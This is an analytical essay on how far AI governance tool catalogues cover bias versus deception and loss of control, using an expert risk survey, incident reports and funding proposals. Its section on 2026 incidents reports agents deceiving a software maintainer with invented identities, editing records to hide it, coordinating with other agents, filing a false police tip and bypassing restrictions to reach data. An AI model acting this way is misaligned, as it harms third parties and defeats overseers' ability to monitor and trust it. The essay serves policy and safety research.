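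| | Biased | Fair | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 7 | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Passed | 12 | 63 | 12 of 75 (16%) |

The test misses 40% of the biased models, but a flag raises the probability of bias from 30% to 72%, which is a good reason to investigate. A pass is less informative because it lowers the probability only to 16%. A company that treated a pass as proof of fairness would deploy 12 biased models.

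SHAP can be useful in a similar way. If it suggests that a loan model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, the developer can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. The explanation is only approximate, but that matters little if it leads the developer to a better test.

Tools can also improve with use. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares how Canada, Chile and Singapore put such tools into practice. Kaye concludes that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some flaws may appear only when people use them.

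Canada has required the use of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019, and users include the transport agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the tool's designers have re-evaluated it several times and updated its criteria. Using a tool can also reveal problems that are hard to foresee. According to the World Privacy Forum, a Chilean social security and medical insurance agency had difficulty balancing the new criteria for responsible AI against vendors' prices.

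In a British trial, delivery managers at Kainos, an IT firm, used a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They generally found the cards helpful, and the cards led teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for a job. Some managers worried about the extra time and how clients would react. The trial didn't measure whether the teams' AI systems caused less harm.

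Tools need feedback to improve, but RAi UK found that toolmakers rarely collect it systematically or explain how they act on it. Bias tools have more potential users who could give feedback, though the few users of a deception test are experts who can examine its results in detail.

### Comparing bias with deception

We can compare bias with deception by counting entries only if similar shares of the tools work and have users. If *N* is the number of listed tools, *w* the share that work and *u* the share of working tools that somebody uses, then:

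working tools in use = *N* × *w* × *u*

Suppose a catalogue lists 100 bias tools and 10 deception tests. The shares below are invented.

| | Bias tools | Deception tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Working and in use, first case | 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 to 1 |
| Working and in use, second case | 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 | 30 to 1 |

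The real gap between tools for bias and tools for deception could be much smaller or larger than the difference in the number of entries. It would be smaller if many bias tools were unused or repeated the same method, and the few frontier developers all used the best deception tests.

It would be larger if most deception tests didn't work, which is plausible because a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. An audit of an employer's past hiring decisions doesn't have this problem, because the decisions have already been recorded.

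The existing studies don't give these shares for bias or deception. Kuehnert and colleagues sorted tools by user and stage of development, not by risk, so their 36% could combine very different shares for the two.

The OECD could collect some of the missing data. Kaye and Dixon propose extending the framework behind its catalogue to cover each tool's validity and reliability, its user ratings, and the commercial interests of its makers and funders. Visitors could then see whether a bias test had found a real problem or had never been tried.

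## What the imbalance implies for research and policy priorities

A shortage of listed tools for deception and loss of control doesn't by itself show that anyone should build more. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The number of listed tools tracks the effort going into a problem.
2. Nothing outside the catalogues fills the gap.
3. Another tool would reduce the risk.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

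The premise about effort is the weakest, because entries can represent very different amounts of work and some effort produces no entry. When Anthropic looked for more incidents of unauthorised access like the four it already knew about, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged.

Many research papers do address AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 1,780 papers on AI safety, the field that studies problems such as loss of control, and 1,775 on AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as discrimination. The similar totals don't prove equal effort, because the two collections come from different kinds of source. Many of the safety papers are about robustness or attacks by outsiders rather than deception.

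Tools outside the public catalogues partly fill the gap. Anyone can download tests for scheming from specialist collections, and frontier developers run their own. But the incidents of 2026 revealed holes in the developers' and evaluators' checks.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The best evidence on the severity of AI risks comes from a late-2025 survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy.

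These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

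None of the topics that lead the catalogues is among the experts' top five. Fairness and accountability lead RAND's inventory, and transparency, fairness and robustness lead the OECD's catalogue.

The ranking only partly reflects concern about alignment problems, though. The dangerous capabilities category includes deception and self-replication, but also weapons development and persuasion. AI that pursues its own goals is a separate category outside the top five. The experts put the chance of such AI causing a catastrophe at roughly 17%, or 9% with practical safeguards.

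They were just as worried about some risks unrelated to deception. Even with safeguards, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic, the same as dangerous capabilities. The catalogues are also short of sustainability tools, so anyone who uses the ranking to argue for more deception tests should also want more tools for measuring energy and water use. Software may be of little help with competition between developers or the concentration of power, which depend more on competition law and agreements between states.

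The percentages should be treated with caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, and earlier research found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks, so their order means almost nothing. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. The study supports the premise that the risk is serious, but the experts weren't asked which safeguards would work.

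The experts also judged that developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities have the most responsibility for addressing nearly every risk, and that users and the wider public are the most vulnerable. A hospital that uses a frontier model, for example, can't retrain it to be honest. A catalogue written for anyone who buys or uses AI therefore mostly reaches people who can do little about these risks.

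### What AI agents did in 2026

The experts gave their ratings before two series of incidents that bear on whether deception and loss of control are hypothetical. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The testers had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

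In the most serious case, an agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public instructions for other agents on how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Editing the record after a challenge is also better evidence of deception than a false statement alone, because the agent was responding to someone's suspicion. But UK AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. This is only a partial explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve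 the task properly.

Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, so the incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

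The second series became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

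The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic also reported that Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data available only for purchase. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that some of the unintended actions happened during internal use rather than tests.

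The false tip is weak evidence of strategic deception, because the model may have been filling in a form as an example. The police could still have acted on it. Taking data that the owner sells is closer to power-seeking, since the model gained access without permission.

Deception and unsanctioned access are therefore no longer hypothetical, although a catastrophic loss of control still is. The attacks in July happened under test conditions that ordinary users never encounter.

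### The case for more work on deception and loss of control

UK AISI makes the strongest case for more work of this kind, arguing that evaluators should find such behaviour before developers release more capable models. In July, the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might have written malicious code that the maintainer didn't recognise.

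UK AISI also warns that its existing tests could miss a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success. The institute considers better methods of searching for failures a key next step.

Some evidence suggests that a test can help a developer improve a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in an Anthropic simulation, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. Anthropic couldn't have measured this change without a test. But 30% is still high, and some of the improvement could be due to the newer model recognising the simulation.

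But neither series of incidents shows that a shortage of deception tests was the main problem. The institute plans tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better checks that a task is solvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

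The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It would put more weight on gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and renewing a model's authorisation. This is a good argument for building more tools against loss of control, many of them monitors and procedures rather than benchmarks.

Monitors have gaps too. By the end of August, Anthropic had scanned recent internal evaluations for escapes and faulty sandboxes. Such a scan could easily miss the false police tip, because filling in a form on a website the model has permission to visit involves neither.

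### The case for harms people already suffer

Other researchers would prioritize discrimination, loss of privacy and similar harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite two versions of this view. Gebru and Torres argue that a focus on future existential threats obscures the harm that existing systems cause. Raji and colleagues argue that people who worry about loss of control assume AI has abilities that deployed systems often lack.

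The strongest argument for this position is that present harms are easier to verify. A rejected job applicant has already suffered a loss, and a regulator can later check whether a new rule reduced such rejections, but nobody can check in the same way whether a deception test prevented a catastrophe. The people already affected also have little power over the systems that judge them, and the experts in the Delphi study rated these people among the most vulnerable.

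A long list of bias tools doesn't answer this argument, because bias is far from solved and even a sound audit may change nothing.

The argument about missing abilities has weakened since Raji and colleagues made it in 2022. An agent that invents identities and presses a stranger to accept malicious code has the ability to deceive. The argument still applies to many simpler systems, such as a benefits model that fails because its data are wrong.

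Work on fairness and research on deception compete less than they seem to. Another bias toolkit would add little where auditors lack data and employers can ignore the results, so money for fairness would often do more good paying for data access and enforcement. Reliable tests are scarcer in deception research. The choice is harder when both need the same people, such as a regulator's few technical staff. It then depends on how the regulator weighs a harm that is certain against one that is unlikely but could be far larger.

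Work on one problem can also make the other worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased language models against marginalised groups. A funder that looked only at toxicity scores would count those methods as progress.

### The danger of false assurance

A third group of researchers doubts that more tests would help unless the tests improve. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow models' general capabilities, so a developer could present gains in capability as gains in safety. For example, if an honesty test ranks ten models in the same order as a general-knowledge exam, it may be measuring knowledge rather than honesty.

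More capable models could also be more honest, so a close match doesn't prove that the test is bad. But the developer should have to show that the test measures something the exam doesn't.

Tests that examine a model's internals can have a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, found that a probe meant to detect truthfulness might instead detect a feature of the sentence, such as whether it contains a negation. Such a probe could work well on the researchers' examples but fail on a real lie.

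An imperfect test can still reduce risk, but only if people don't relax other safeguards because of it. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and monitoring after release stops 80 of these before they cause harm. A new test finds 30 of the 100 before release, and the developers fix them.

| | Dangerous models released | Share stopped by monitoring | Models that cause harm |
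|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Test, same monitoring | 70 | 80% | 14 |
| Test, weaker monitoring | 70 | 50% | 35 |

If developers keep monitoring as before, the test prevents six harmful cases. If a pass makes them so confident that monitoring stops only half of the remaining dangerous models, there are 15 more harmful cases than without the test. The test reduces harm as long as monitoring still stops more than about 71% of those models. At that rate, 70 × (1 − 0.714) ≈ 20 harmful cases occur, the same number as without the test.

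Whether another tool would reduce risk depends partly on what developers do when a model passes. This is a reason to publish a test's known blind spots with its results. The argument against building the test at all is weak, because without it the developers in the example would release 30 additional dangerous models.

### Where AI safety and AI ethics differ and overlap

People who prioritise present harms and those who prioritise loss of control rarely debate each other in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the two main conferences in that field. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they extended an earlier dataset with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The collection runs to July 2025.

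They then used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sorted the papers into four groups, leaving out 19 whose full text was not online:

| Relation to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 95.4% |
| Coexistence: ideas from both, but little debate | 72 |
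| Bridging: real debate and a shared approach | 59 |
| Confrontation: rejection of the other field's approach | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the scoring can't distinguish researchers who avoid the other field from those who have nothing to say about it. A paper on measuring bias in face recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss self-replication. Open hostility was rare, with only 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers rejecting the other field's approach.

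The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers, and their agreement with GPT-6 Luna was only moderate at first (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so some of the rise may reflect the model's influence.

Ethics and safety research differ in subject and method. Ethics papers deal with racial disparities, facial recognition, management by algorithm and people's ability to challenge a decision, and they often involve the people affected in the research. Safety papers deal with catastrophic risks, backdoors, collusion between agents and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reach an answer. Safety methods include studying a model's internal workings.

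Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, prevent misuse, govern AI and give AI systems suitable values. They also share doubts about testing. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters of the papers from each field discussed what evidence a safety claim needs.

Better standards for tests would serve both priorities, because auditors need to know whether a bias score predicts unfair decisions, and evaluators need to know whether a deception score predicts lies in ordinary use. Some records could also serve both. For example, a full log of an agent's actions could show that the agent rejected applicants from one group more often, or that it lied about checking their references.

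Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, so their study has little information about who receives it. They also excluded online forums, where some of the sharper arguments take place.

### What catalogues and funders could do

The easiest improvement would be for the OECD and DSIT to link to specialist collections such as Inspect Evals. The OECD already lists Inspect, so it could start by adding a link in that entry. The link would stay useful as the collection grows, without anyone having to copy every test into the catalogue. But it would help only visitors who found the entry, so the OECD should also make the names of individual tests searchable.

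A label for loss of control would help more people, but a single label would be too broad. It could cover a shutdown test, a monitor and a general risk policy, and labelling would be inconsistent because people disagree on what loss of control means. Separate labels for deception, power-seeking, self-replication and evading oversight would be clearer. Another field could record whether a test measures what a model can do or what it tends to do.

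Existing work shows that labelling by risk is possible. One framework in MIT's database of safeguards, for example, links the risk of AI pursuing its own goals to a system for checking a model's alignment. Saeri and colleagues found that language models were useful for suggesting categories when people reviewed the suggestions, but unreliable at extracting safeguards from documents without supervision. The OECD could therefore keep using ChatGPT for labels if somebody checked the rarer ones.

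The OECD could also publish a list of gaps, but the list would have to distinguish three situations: no listed tool, a tool available elsewhere, and no good tool known anywhere. Otherwise a company might pay for a deception test when a free one is available outside the catalogue.

A numerical gap score could mislead in another way. To compare how vulnerable a sector is with how often federal documents on a risk mention it, Hung and colleagues use this formula:

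gap = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − share of documents that mention the sector

Experts rate vulnerability from 1 to 5. If they gave banking a 4 for some risk, which is 0.75 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 30% of the documents on that risk mentioned banking, the gap would be 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. But even a sector rated 3 would have a gap unless at least half of the documents mentioned it. Hung and colleagues warn that such scores can only be used to rank sectors, not to measure how much regulation is missing. Subtracting a catalogue's share of deception tools from an expert rating would have the same limit.

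Incidents would be a better starting point for a list of gaps. The OECD runs an incident monitor as well as its catalogue, and one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers earlier unauthorised access by Claude models. If each entry linked to tools that might have prevented the incident, the entries without links would show where to look for gaps. People would have to check the links, since AI generates the monitor's summaries. The method would also miss harms that haven't happened yet.

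These changes would make existing tools easier to find, but they wouldn't create the tests that no company wants to buy. Governments could pay for those through grants, public institutes or a levy on frontier developers, like the one that will fund New York's incident-reporting office. A levy fits the experts' view of who is responsible, as long as the developers who pay it don't choose the tests.

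Funders should reward more than the number of new benchmarks. They could hold back part of a grant until an independent team has tried the benchmark on models with known faults, measured how often it raises false alarms, and checked whether models recognise it. They should also pay to keep the benchmark working with new models. The same conditions would suit grants for bias tools, which should also require that the auditors using the tools have access to real decisions.
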